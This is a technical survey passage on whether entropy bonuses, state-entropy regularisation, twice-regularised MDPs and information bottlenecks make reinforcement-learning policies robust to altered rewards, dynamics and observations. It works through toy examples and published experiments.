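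The last comparison was with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two adversarial training methods from Tessler, Efroni and Mannor. In PR-MDP, an adversary occasionally takes over the policy's action during training, and in NR-MDP it adds a disturbance to the action. Eysenbach and Levine tested all the policies on simulated walking robots whose masses differed from those in training, with 30 episodes for each of five random seeds. Soft actor-critic with a high temperature did at least as well overall as the two adversarial methods.

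Soft actor-critic is newer than the algorithm underlying PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which could explain part of that result. To check, Eysenbach and Levine gave the adversarial methods larger networks, a second value estimate and more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, although PR-MDP with a larger network became the best method on the hopper at high masses. Neither adversary had changed any masses during training, so the comparison doesn't test an entropy bonus against training on changed masses. It shows that the bonus can match adversarial training when the disturbance is new to both policies.

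### When the bonus picks the wrong state

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, argue that the entropy bonus can make a policy avoid the states it needs to reach. Their toy example has two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. A negative first choice leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second choice between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other gives −20. In the bad state, every choice gives −1.

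The best policy goes to the good state and then picks a number near zero. With α = 1, however, the good state gives the policy little room to be random. Its soft value is

log( 0.2·e¹ + 1.8·e⁻²⁰ ) ≈ −0.61,

compared with log(2·e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31 for the bad state. After discounting by 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304, so the bad state looks better. It offers ten times as wide a range of acceptable choices, which is worth log 10, or 2.30, and that outweighs the difference of 2 in reward. Below a temperature of about 0.87, the preference reverses.

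The effect was stronger in the trained policies than in the exact solution, which goes to the bad state only 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic reached the bad state on almost every run because its policy has a single peak, and training placed that peak in the wrong half of the action range. PPO, a common algorithm that Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the right choice.

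The choice could still be right if a disturbance made the policy miss the narrow range more than about 9.5% of the time, because the bad state would then give the higher return. But the bonus doesn't properly account for that risk. Raising the penalty for a miss from 20 to 1,000 would barely change either soft value, because the calculation already treats actions that miss as ones the policy will never take.

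Zhang and colleagues generalise the example to any task with continuous actions. They choose a state and insert an extra state before each of its possible successors. In each extra state, one range of actions leads to the original successor and another ends the run. By adjusting the widths of the two ranges and the final reward, they can make any behaviour at the chosen state optimal under the entropy objective, including the worst one, without changing which policy has the highest return. This proves that no temperature is safe for every task. A given task may still have a safe temperature, because they fit the extra states to a particular temperature.

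### Cars, quadrotors and what tuning repairs

Zhang and colleagues also compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six control tasks, using five random seeds. Soft actor-critic did worse at keeping a fast car on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path and making a four-legged robot walk. In one situation where the car was about to leave the track, PPO braked and steered back, while soft actor-critic drove farther off, towards states where it could act more randomly. When the researchers removed the entropy term, the value estimates favoured a small range of actions close to what PPO did.

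Soft actor-critic did better on the other three tasks: balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping. At the wall, PPO learned to move straight ahead because each step forward earned some reward. Its policy then became too predictable to find the way around. The entropy bonus helped there by improving exploration during training. All six comparisons measure return under normal conditions, so they don't show how the policies would perform under attack.

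To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained two value estimates, one that included future entropy and one that didn't. The policy update used the second estimate wherever the two differed strongly on which actions were good. The policy still received the entropy bonus for its current action, so the change addressed only the future entropy, which had caused the problem in the toy example. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation for three tasks.

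| Task | Fixed temperature (0.2) | One automatically tuned temperature | Adaptive in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor gave the clearest result. Tuning a single temperature for the whole task made it worse, whereas deciding state by state roughly halved the loss. The car also improved, but its returns varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. The hopper kept most of its performance on average but became much less consistent. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a test of their theory rather than a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates reliably is hard when there are many possible actions. They didn't test whether the repaired policies still tolerate disturbances, as the entropy bonus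 is supposed to help them do.

### Where a policy can afford to be random

The toy example suggests that, roughly, the bonus favours an option with more room for error when α times the log of the ratio between the two ranges of acceptable actions exceeds the difference in reward. In the pushing task, many routes lead to the goal, so the policy can vary its actions with little loss of reward. The quadrotor has only a narrow range of good actions at each critical moment, and mistakes there are hard to undo. Zhang and colleagues found that soft actor-critic learned to fly it when they fixed two of the four rotors and simplified the controls, but always failed with all four under realistic dynamics.

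An entropy bonus can still suit a task that needs precision in some places. Eysenbach and Levine trained a policy with this bonus to cross a flat area with costly regions near the start. The policy acted almost deterministically while passing those regions and more randomly afterward. It often got around an L-shaped obstacle added for the test, while an ordinary policy always ran into it. Adding the same amount of noise to every action helped the ordinary policy get past the obstacle but also pushed it into the costly regions. Peg insertion also needs precision, at the very end, and a reward of 100 for success gave the policy a strong incentive to stop acting randomly by then.

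## Does visiting more states protect better, and what can no entropy bonus do?

A policy can choose actions quite randomly and still follow nearly the same route each time. A robot that wobbles down one corridor has high policy entropy, but a single obstacle there can stop it. State entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its visits over states, rises when the robot also uses the next corridor. Ashlag and colleagues proved guarantees for state entropy bonuses and found in experiments that they helped most when something blocked the usual route. They also proved that no entropy bonus can exactly reproduce the worst case over altered dynamics.

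### A fork with two corridors

Suppose each run starts at a fork and continues through the five squares of either the left or the right corridor. A policy that always goes left spends a sixth of its time on each of six squares, so its state entropy is log 6, or 1.79. If it picks a corridor at random, its state entropy rises by 0.58, to 2.37. Its policy entropy rises by log 2 at the fork and nowhere else, which averages to 0.12 per step over the run. At the same weight, a state entropy bonus rewards using both corridors five times as much as a policy entropy bonus does, and the ratio grows with the length of the corridors.

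### The adversary behind state entropy

The reward duality for KL penalties also works with states in place of actions. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the policy spends in state s, S the number of states, and c(s) the average amount by which an adversary cuts the reward there. The adversary has a budget ε and may choose any cuts that satisfy

α·log[ (1/S)·Σ exp(c(s)/α) ] ≤ ε.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for every policy,

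worst-case return = routine return − α·[log S − H(d)] − ε.

Because the shares d(s) must sum to 1, "return" here means the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the policy's visits and even visits. In the fork example, with α = 1, the policy that always goes left can lose 0.61 per step on top of ε, while the policy that uses both corridors can lose only 0.03.

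The worst-case adversary cuts the reward in state s by c(s) = α·log[S·d(s)] + ε. The published formula for the worst-case reward omits the α·log S term. The cut is largest in the states where the policy spends the most time. With policy entropy, the adversary instead responds to the action probabilities within each state.

A positive ε also allows changes that only lower rewards, which the earlier KL version excluded. As before, a fixed ε has no effect on training. As written, the set of allowed changes does depend on the policy, because c(s) averages over the policy's actions. If the adversary must lower the reward of every action in a state by the same amount, the set no longer depends on the policy, and the worst case stays the same.

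The coefficient α determines how far the adversary can concentrate its cuts. As α approaches zero, the adversary can cut the reward in any single state by at most ε. As α goes to infinity, only the average cut over all states has to stay within ε. With two states and a budget of ε = 0.5, an adversary that leaves the second state's reward alone can cut the first state's reward by 0.5 when α is near zero, by 0.83 when α = 1, and by almost 1 when α is very large. If it also raises the second reward, the cut to the first can grow without limit as α increases. The set of allowed reward changes therefore expands with α, and so does the possible loss for a policy that visits states unevenly.

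Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, reached a similar result from the opposite direction. They started with an attacker who has one budget for the whole task and may choose any reward function within a distance k of the original. Measured as ordinary Euclidean distance, the worst-case return is exactly

routine return − k·‖f‖,

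where f lists the share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action, and ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. A policy that divides its time evenly over 4 combinations can lose k/2 per step, and one that covers 16 can lose only k/4. This penalty isn't an entropy, but it also favours even visits. The uncertainty set is easier to understand than the one for state entropy, since it treats cuts and raises alike and doesn't depend on the policy.

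### A lower bound for altered dynamics

For altered dynamics, Ashlag and colleagues prove a lower bound instead of an equality. Write d′(s) for the share of time the same policy spends in state s under the new dynamics. The uncertainty set contains all dynamics for which

α·log[ (1/S)·Σ (d(s)/d′(s))^(1/α) ] ≤ ε,

and for positive rewards the bound is

worst-case return ≥ exp( E[log r] − α·[log S − H(d)] − ε ).

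The right-hand side uses the routine dynamics throughout, as the proof does, although the published statement has the altered dynamics there. As in the policy entropy theorem, the proof rewrites the change in dynamics as a change in reward. This set is better behaved than the one in that theorem because unchanged dynamics make every ratio equal to 1 and use none of ε, so the set is never empty and any positive ε allows some real change.

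Suppose a policy divides its time equally between two areas, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 2, so its return is 1.5. Let α = 1. If new dynamics can raise its share of time in the lower-reward area to 60%, the worst-case return is 1.40 and the bound guarantees 1.36. If they can raise the share to 80%, the worst-case return is 1.20 and the bound guarantees only 0.91. The second guarantee is useless because the reward is at least 1 in both areas, so the bound is informative only for small shifts.

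The guarantee also doesn't cover a new wall. If the policy used to visit the square where the wall now stands, d′(s) is zero there, the ratio is infinite, and no budget covers the change. If the reward is zero in any state the policy visits, E[log r] is minus infinity and the guarantee is zero. This happens in many benchmark tasks, which give no reward until the agent reaches its goal.

Adding a policy entropy bonus of the same weight gives a bound that is lower over the same set. This difference between the formulas doesn't show that policy entropy does harm, because a given policy satisfies both bounds whichever bonus it was trained with. Ashlag and colleagues note that policy entropy often helped in their experiments.

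### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty eight-by-eight grid in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner and can step forward, turn left or turn right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. One group of agents had no bonus, another had a policy entropy bonus, and a third had bonuses for both policy entropy and state entropy. The researchers used the strongest bonuses that lowered routine performance by less than 5%. They trained 25 agents of each kind from different random seeds and tested each agent for 200 episodes on three changes it had never seen.

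The first test added a wall six squares long in a random column. The agents with a state entropy bonus reached the goal significantly more often than the other two groups. The second test put obstacles on seven random squares. Both bonuses beat ordinary training, and policy entropy alone had a slight advantage. A small random deviation is enough to get past one blocked square, whereas a long wall requires a different route.

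In the third test, the goal moved to a random square. Policy entropy helped, and adding state entropy helped much more, especially when the new goal was far from the old one. This fits the reward theorem. If the reward can be anywhere, the worst case is the square the policy visits least, so visiting all squares equally makes the worst case as good as possible. But the test measures how well an agent searches, not how well it completes a known task under attack.

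The puck-pushing result mentioned earlier comes from the same study. The researchers used Pusher, the simulated arm from Eysenbach and Levine's obstacle experiment, with a similar set of three blocks in the way, and measured state entropy over the puck's position. Success with the blocks in place rose as the state entropy bonus got stronger, then levelled off.

Since these agents also had a policy entropy bonus, either bonus could have produced the improvement. Training with state entropy alone was unstable, so Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and continued training it for two million steps with only the state entropy bonus. Its policy entropy fell sharply, but its state entropy, return and success at getting around the blocks hardly changed. This is good evidence that the variety of routes provides the protection, at least in this task.

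In these tests, the wall and the goal moved at random and the blocks stood in the same place for every agent, so no change was chosen to hurt a particular policy. Eysenbach and Levine's peg task was a harder test in that respect, because a search chose the hole displacements to hurt each policy.

### Why a few runs are not enough

A policy's state entropy is a property of all its runs together, so training has to estimate it from a sample. Ashlag and colleagues used the distance from each visited state to its nearest neighbours in the sample, and gave the agent a larger bonus for states far from the others. On Pusher they varied how many runs went into each estimate, keeping the total at 32 runs per batch and retuning the bonus each time. With four runs per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy, and with very few runs it could do worse. Routine performance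 stayed about the same throughout, so a developer who tested only in routine conditions wouldn't notice the loss.

They offer two explanations, one of which is statistical. With n runs and states described by D numbers, the error of the entropy estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D), compared with n^(−1/2) for an estimate of the return. Halving the error takes four times as many runs for the return but 64 times as many for state entropy when D = 6. On Pusher, however, the entropy covered only the puck's two coordinates. The two rates are the same when D = 2, so the statistical problem is probably not the main cause there.

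The other explanation is that the bonus rewards the wrong behaviour when it is estimated from a small sample. In the fork example, every run visits six squares, so the entropy measured from a single run is log 6 whether or not the policy ever changes corridor. The policy can raise that figure only by taking a longer route. Ashlag and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of two rows and six columns, where the bonus favours one long, fixed path through as many squares as possible, so the policy loses both speed and variety. Larger samples reduce the problem, but four runs can reveal at most four different routes.

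Newer methods may make state entropy easier to maximise. *SEMDICE* (2025) describes an algorithm that learned to cover a two-dimensional space evenly from 100,000 interactions, while the competing methods that also did so needed close to two million. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) compute the policy in deterministic grid worlds without sampling runs to estimate state visits. Both papers are about exploration, so whether these efficiency gains carry over to robustness is an open question.

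### What constant reward rules out

The reward theorem gives the worst case exactly, while the theorem for dynamics gives only a lower bound. Ashlag and colleagues show that no better proof could close this gap. Suppose some bonus Ω(π, p) depended only on the policy π and the routine dynamics p, and matched the worst case over a set of altered dynamics for every reward function:

worst-case return = routine return + Ω(π, p).

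Now suppose every step gives the same reward c. The policy then earns an average of c per step under routine dynamics and under any other dynamics, so its worst case is also c. The equation becomes c = c + Ω(π, p), so Ω(π, p) must be zero. The same argument applies to every policy and all routine dynamics. Since Ω doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for all other rewards too.

The theorem covers policy entropy, state entropy, divergence from a fixed action prior, and the mutual information between history and action, none of which depends on the reward. Lower bounds remain possible, because a bound only has to stay at or below the true worst case. An exact match is also possible with a regulariser that depends on the reward.

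The proof concerns the size of the worst-case return, but an entropy bonus of fixed weight can also pick the wrong policy. Suppose all rewards are multiplied by 1,000 while the set of altered dynamics stays the same. Every worst-case return also grows by a factor of 1,000, so the same policy remains the most robust. But the bonus now matters a thousand times less relative to the rewards, so training moves towards the policy with the highest routine return. In the example of the two bridges, that policy takes the narrow bridge, which did badly under attack. A designer can increase the weight to compensate, but then the right weight depends on the reward.

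### When entropy makes bad luck worse

An entropy bonus can also increase the risk from ordinary chance. A common measure of this risk is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst β share of runs, for example the worst 10%. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any bonus weight, any β between 0 and 1 and any amount M, there is a task in which the entropy bonus lowers the CVaR by M. This holds for both policy entropy and state entropy.

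Their proof uses a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same average return. Suppose, for illustration, that the safe action always returns 10, while the gamble returns −960 a quarter of the time and 333.2 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. Ordinary training picks the safe action, and its CVaR is 10. With a policy entropy bonus of weight 1, the difference of 0.1 has little effect on the policy's choice, and it gambles 47.5% of the time. About 12% of all runs then return −960, so the worst 10% all do, and the CVaR is −960. Making the loss larger, and raising the prize to keep the average at 9.9, lowers the CVaR without limit.

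This is also a failure of robustness to altered dynamics, because at β = 10% the CVaR equals the lowest average return that an attacker could cause by making any outcome up to ten times as likely. A policy that always plays safe has no bad outcome for the attacker to make more likely. The theorem doesn't show how common such tasks are, but it means that a designer who cares about rare disasters can't rely on entropy alone.

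### A penalty that takes future rewards into account

Derman and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by making the penalty depend on both the policy and the value function v, which gives the expected return from each state onwards. They call the result a twice regularised process. In each state, an attacker may change the list of rewards by a distance of at most a and the table of transition probabilities by at most b. Robust evaluation of a policy then amounts to ordinary evaluation with a penalty in each state of

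‖π_s‖·( a + γ·b·‖v‖ ).

Here ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. It is 1 if the policy always picks the same action and 0.71 if it chooses evenly between two. The penalty therefore favours random actions, as an entropy bonus does, but its strength depends on how much reward the policy could lose later.

Each state has its own budget because shared budgets make the problem much harder. Even evaluating one policy against a general convex set of dynamics is strongly NP-hard, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

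The constant-reward test exposes a flaw in the penalty. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, every state has a value of 10 and altered dynamics can do no harm, yet ‖v‖ is well above zero. In *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) traced the problem to the uncertainty set, which includes "dynamics" whose probabilities don't add up to 1, so an attacker can remove some of the expected future reward. They require the changes in probability to cancel out. This replaces ‖v‖ with the spread of the values around their mean, so the penalty counts only differences in value that an attacker could exploit. For two states worth 10 each, the spread is zero. For states worth 10 and 0, it is 7.07, while ‖v‖ is 10.

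This approach covers only small changes in dynamics. To guarantee that their algorithm converges, Derman and colleagues require b to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), which is 0.022 for a grid of 25 squares with γ = 0.9. They also impose a second limit, which they found hard to interpret. It works out to the smallest transition probability in the state, which is zero if any transition is impossible. In a grid where the agent can reach only neighbouring squares, the attacker therefore cannot change the dynamics. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing changes only among transitions that are already possible. Their method still doesn't cover a new wall, because the wall makes the agent stay put where it would always have moved, a transition that was impossible before.

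Within those limits, the penalty saves much computation. Derman and colleagues used it to find a robust policy on a five-by-five grid in 0.03 seconds, compared with 118.6 seconds for a standard robust method that solves a minimisation problem at every step. Ordinary planning took 0.01 seconds.

A longer version of the paper, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), adds learning experiments on three classic control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Agents trained on one version of each task and were then tested with different physical properties, such as changed gravity. Penalised agents did about as well as agents trained by the standard robust method and needed roughly a tenth of the computing time per update. Both usually did better than ordinary agents, though all three did equally well when the pole's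 mass changed. Penalised agents also did better than ordinary ones when the physics changed abruptly after 20 steps.

The theory doesn't readily explain these gains. The experiments used a version of the penalty that has a separate budget for each action and doesn't depend on ‖π_s‖. All the budgets were the same size, so the penalty subtracted the same amount from the reward at every step. On the arm and the car, where the reward is −1 at each step until the agent succeeds, the fastest policy is still the best. On the cart, where each step with the pole upright earns a reward of 1, the policy that balances longest is still the best if the deduction is small. Since the penalty barely changed which policy the networks were supposed to find, it probably helped by changing how they learned.

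## Does a policy that uses less information resist attack?

An attacker who alters a policy's observations can do harm only through the information the policy uses from them. One possible defence is therefore to train the policy to use as little information as possible. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives the example of a lane-keeping system that receives millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few, about the car's position in its lane. Its method penalises the policy for each bit it uses during training. The resulting policies coped better with missing observations, altered physics and a mild attack, though their return in routine conditions was often somewhat lower. But the method limits only the average amount of information used in routine conditions, and an attacker can choose the observations that change the policy's behaviour most.

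### A price for each bit

An information bottleneck is a training objective that rewards keeping information useful for a task and penalises keeping the rest. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), which deals with attacks outside reinforcement learning, gives the general form as finding a representation Z of the input X that maximises I(Z; Y) − β·I(X; Z), where Y is what the network has to predict.

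In reinforcement learning, the expected return replaces I(Z; Y). An encoder φ(z | s) turns the observation s into a representation z, usually a list of numbers with some random noise, and a second network picks the action from z alone. The action can't contain more information about the observation than z does, so limiting I(s; z) also limits I(s; a). Training maximises the expected return minus λ·I(s; z), where λ is the penalty per bit.

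Computing I(s; z) requires the overall distribution of representations, p(z), which is impractical for a neural network. The variational bound replaces it with a distribution m(z) that the designer can choose freely, also called a prior:

I(s; z) ≤ E[ log φ(z | s) − log m(z) ].

The right-hand side exceeds the mutual information by exactly the KL divergence of p(z) from m(z), so a prior closer to p(z) gives a tighter bound. Suppose a car is left or right of the lane's centre equally often, and the encoder outputs −1 or +1 plus normal noise with variance 1. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 gives a bound of 0.72 bits. Raising the prior's variance to 2, the actual variance of z, lowers the bound to 0.50 bits. The mutual information is about 0.49 bits.

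Igl and colleagues (2019) and Lu and colleagues (2020) used information bottlenecks to help policies generalise to new environments. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, both methods compress each observation separately and use a fixed normal prior. Lu and colleagues also subtract a penalty for using information from the reward, which gives the policy a reason to avoid states that require a lot of it.

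### A refund for what the policy could predict

A policy that compresses each observation separately repeatedly uses bits on information it could have predicted. If a light alternates between red and green at every step, encoding its colour with a fixed prior takes 1 bit per step, or 100 bits over 100 steps. A policy that predicts the next colour from the last one needs only the first bit. If the light fails to alternate one time in ten, a policy that predicts well needs 0.47 bits per step.

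Robust predictable control therefore learns its prior. A third network, m(z′ | z, a), predicts the next representation from the current representation and action. The policy trains on the reward

r̃ = r + λ·[ log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′) ],

where s′ is the next observation and z′ its representation. The φ term is the payment for the new representation, and the m term is what Eysenbach and colleagues call a refund for the part that was predictable. On average, the charge is the KL divergence of the encoder's output from the prediction.

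A policy can use less information by relying on a more predictable representation or by visiting more predictable states. In a simulated driving task, policies with tighter information limits overtook fewer cars. In another, where overtaking was impossible, they kept a longer distance from the car ahead. The policy used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back. The limits therefore changed how the policy behaved as well as what it perceived, much like taking the wide bridge instead of the narrow one.

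The total charge bounds the new information that the policy takes from each observation, which is the relevant quantity for an attack on observations. Eysenbach and colleagues present it as an upper bound on the mutual information between all the states in a run and all the representations, but that isn't quite right, because the policy's own random choices also affect the states. If a robot flips a coin and moves left or right accordingly, its next position reveals the result, so state and representation share 1 bit even though the robot observed nothing and the charge is zero.

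The training loop, which involves no attacker, starts by drawing a batch of past transitions from memory. It computes the policy's information use for each, subtracts λ times that amount from the reward, and updates an estimate of future reward. This estimate may use the full state, because the finished policy doesn't need the estimate. The loop then adjusts the encoder, the prior and the action network to raise the estimated reward and reduce information use. It raises λ if average information use is above the designer's limit and lowers λ if it is below.

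The entropy bonus is a special case, in which the representation is the action itself and the prior is uniform.

### What the compressed policies withstood

Eysenbach and colleagues first compared how much reward each method earned for a given number of bits, using four simulated robot tasks and two tasks with camera images, with five random seeds. On Walker, a two-legged robot, their method earned 3,562 at 0.3 bits per observation. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which has its own memory, earned 1,978, and the two single-observation bottlenecks earned about 530. These returns were measured without attacks. They show that prediction greatly reduces the reward lost to compression, but they are not evidence of robustness.

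The first robustness test removed observations at random. None of the policies had trained with missing observations. Robust predictable control filled each gap with its predicted representation. Its competitors included the recurrent bottleneck and ordinary policies paired with separately trained prediction models. All did about equally well with every observation present, but robust predictable control did better than the others as more observations went missing.

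Eysenbach and colleagues then attacked policies for Ant, a four-legged robot, in two ways. The first attack moved the robot's actual state a short distance in the direction that most reduced the expected return. They repeated this from 20 states for each policy. A policy limited to 0.3 bits withstood larger shifts than an unrestricted one. Policies that used 3 bits or more ended up on their backs, while those that used fewer stayed upright. The second attack left the true state unchanged but altered the observation at every step. Policies that used fewer bits also did better under this attack, earning more reward.

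Compressed policies also did better when the researchers made Ant's body heavier or reduced its friction with the ground. The researchers used much larger changes than earlier studies had, because ordinary policies were already robust to the smaller ones.

These comparisons didn't include an adversarially trained policy, and Eysenbach and colleagues don't claim that compression is the best route to robustness. They also acknowledge that policies that use few bits often earn less reward in routine conditions, which they think is probably unavoidable.

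### A weak attack can flatter a bottleneck

The observation attack took only three gradient steps per observation, each in the direction that, according to the gradient, most lowers the expected return. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) found that short attacks of this kind have made bottlenecks look more robust than they are in image classification.

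Bottleneck classifiers trained on handwritten digits did much better than an unprotected network against an attack that used a single gradient step, but the attack was too weak to show that they were robust. At the largest attack strength, an attacker could turn every image a uniform grey, leaving the classifier to guess among ten digits. The bottleneck models still scored above 10%, so the attack had missed perturbations that certainly existed. Under a 40-step attack of moderate strength, accuracy fell to zero as the number of random restarts increased.

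On colour photographs, a combination of stronger attacks reduced the unprotected networks to zero accuracy. The best bottleneck model kept 15.8% accuracy, with large differences between random seeds. The bottleneck had made the loss surface so flat around the original image that gradients were of little use to the attacker. Korshunova and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence. The attack on Ant was much shorter than the 40-step attack Korshunova and colleagues used, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe no test that would reveal this flatness.

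Another of their experiments shows that a policy can use few bits and still use the wrong ones. Each input had two features, and the sign of either could predict the label. The first feature's sign was always correct, and its size ranged up to 10. The second feature's sign was correct 90% of the time, and its size never exceeded 1. One bit from the first feature is enough for perfect accuracy, and an attacker who can shift each feature by 1 could flip the first feature's sign in only a tenth of cases. But the bottleneck classifier also relied on the second feature, whose sign the same attacker can always flip.

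### A second laboratory's results

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) reran robust predictable control against soft actor-critic, with both built on the same code and 20 random seeds per task. The table shows the average routine scores.

| Task | Robust predictable control | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| H1 robot, walking | 26 | 85 |
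| Hopper, standing | 568 | 683 |
| Walker, walking | 940 | 962 |
| Cheetah, running | 772 | 811 |
| Humanoid, walking | 53 | 317 |
| Quadruped, walking | 842 | 738 |

The compressed policies did worse on five of the six tasks and barely learned to walk with the two most complex bodies. Under disturbance, they kept a slightly larger share of their undisturbed scores than soft actor-critic did. With the robot's mass raised by half, they kept 78.7% and soft actor-critic kept 73.2%. With the strongest observation noise, the figures were 79.9% and 77.7%.

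These percentages don't show which policy scored higher. When You and colleagues added observation noise of strength 0.04 and scaled the scores on each task by the best method's score, soft actor-critic averaged 0.72 and robust predictable control averaged 0.57. The compressed policies lost less to the noise, but they scored lower to begin with. All of these disturbances were random or fixed in advance, so they are easier to withstand than an attack.

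Other ways of making a policy simple may reduce its score less. You and colleagues' own method lets the policy use its observations freely but penalises action sequences that are hard to predict. It outscored soft actor-critic on all six tasks and kept slightly more of its score under every disturbance they tried. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) had earlier rewarded action sequences that a standard file-compression algorithm could shorten. In that paper's tests, the resulting policy earned the most at every level of observation noise, although it lost about the same share of its score as soft actor-critic. In You and colleagues' experiments, however, the same method scored below soft actor-critic on all six tasks.

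More recent bottleneck research has different aims or still treats robustness as a matter of tuning. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the messages between cooperating agents to keep a message useful even if it is cut off partway. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) recommends increasing the penalty on information gradually during training, because strong compression may improve robustness but also remove useful information.

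### Running without observations

The project page for *Robust Predictable Control* describes the policies as "(provably and empirically) more robust". The most relevant proof concerns a policy that stops using its observations and runs open-loop, which means that it takes each new representation from the learned prior. Let C be the limit on the total charge for a run and R_max the highest return any run can have. Switching off the observations then costs at most

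R_max·√(C/2).

To prove this, Eysenbach and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole runs with and without observations. The dynamics and the action network are the same in both cases, so they cancel out and leave only the sum of the charges. The KL divergence between the two distributions over runs is therefore at most C. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(C/2). If every return lies between 0 and R_max, the average returns differ by at most R_max√(C/2). The published lemma omits this condition on returns. If returns can be as low as −R_max, the maximum difference doubles.

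The bound is uninformative once C reaches 2, because it then allows the policy to lose its entire return. Pinsker's inequality in this form uses natural logarithms, so C is in nats, and 1 bit equals 0.693 nats. C also covers a whole run, whereas the experiments set limits per observation. With γ = 0.99, which amounts to runs of about 100 steps, C must average less than 0.02 nats per step for the bound to be informative, as Eysenbach and colleagues calculate. The table converts some of the rates from their experiments.

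| Bits per step | Nats per run (C) | Largest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 2.0 | 1.0 × R_max |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.9 × R_max |
| 0.3 | 20.8 | 3.2 × R_max |
| 3 | 208 | 10.2 × R_max |

Only the first row is borderline informative, and none of the reported policies reached it. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of R_max would require a rate of about 0.0003 bits per step, a thousandth of the rate in the Walker comparison. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, and if its "bits" are really nats, the bound is even weaker.

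A related lemma gives a lower bound on the open-loop return. If every step gives a reward of 1, any policy has a return of 99, counting from the first discounted step. At 0.3 bits per step, the lemma's lower bound is less than one millionth. The remaining lemma concerns generalisation to new environments drawn at random from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover attacks, which aren't chosen at random.

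None of these results covers altered observations. An open-loop policy is immune to them, and with a small enough C it would still perform well. But the policy would need a way to detect when to stop using its sensors. Until then, the encoder processes the attacker's observations like any others.

### Rare observations cost almost nothing

Mutual information is an average over the observations made in routine conditions. A robot might always drive left unless it sees a particular mark on the wall, which makes it drive right. If the mark appears once in a thousand steps, the mutual information between observation and action is only 0.011 bits, far below any limit in the experiments. But an attacker who can show the mark at will decides which way the robot drives at every step.

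If the mark never appears during training, the mutual information is zero no matter how the robot would react to it. A limit on an average, however strict, does not constrain the policy's response to observations that the average leaves out. The same is true of a penalty on the information between history and action.

The networks in robust predictable control allow such reactions. The encoder outputs a normal distribution whose mean can be anywhere from −30 to 30 and whose standard deviation can be as small as 0.1, so two observations could produce representations 600 standard deviations apart. During training, the penalty on information discourages such large gaps for the observations the robot encounters. Whether it also does so for altered observations depends on how the network generalises.

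Protection against a chosen observation needs a limit that holds for every pair of similar observations. Differential privacy provides one. It arose as a way to let statisticians publish results from a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Applied to a policy, it requires that for a true state x, an altered reading x̂ and every action a,

π(a | x̂) ≤ e^ρ·π(a | x), and the same with x and x̂ exchanged,

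where ρ depends on how far apart the two readings are. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the policy picks "left" with probability 0.7. After the alteration, that probability must lie between 0.668 and 0.729. If costs are never negative, the expected cost of this one decision can rise by at most a factor of e^0.1, or 10.5%. The robot with the mark on the wall fails the test for any finite ρ, because the probability of driving right jumps from 0 to 1.

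### From an average limit to a limit for every pair

Pacelli and Majumdar (2021), in *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*, found a case in which an average limit does lead to a pairwise one. Their controller minimises an expected cost H(x, a) while its average KL divergence from an action prior π0 stays below a limit. The exact solution has the same form as the regularised policy for the two-armed bandit, with cost in place of reward:

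π(a | x) = π0(a)·exp(−H(x, a)/α) / Z(x).

Here α is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d changes the cost of any action by at most l·d. The exponential then changes by a factor of at most exp(l·d/α). Z(x) is an average of such exponentials, so it changes by at most the same factor. Together they give

ρ = 2·l·d/α.

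If l is 0.5 per metre, α is 1 and the sensor is wrong by 10 centimetres, then ρ is 0.1, as in the example above. A stronger penalty or a smoother cost function lowers ρ.

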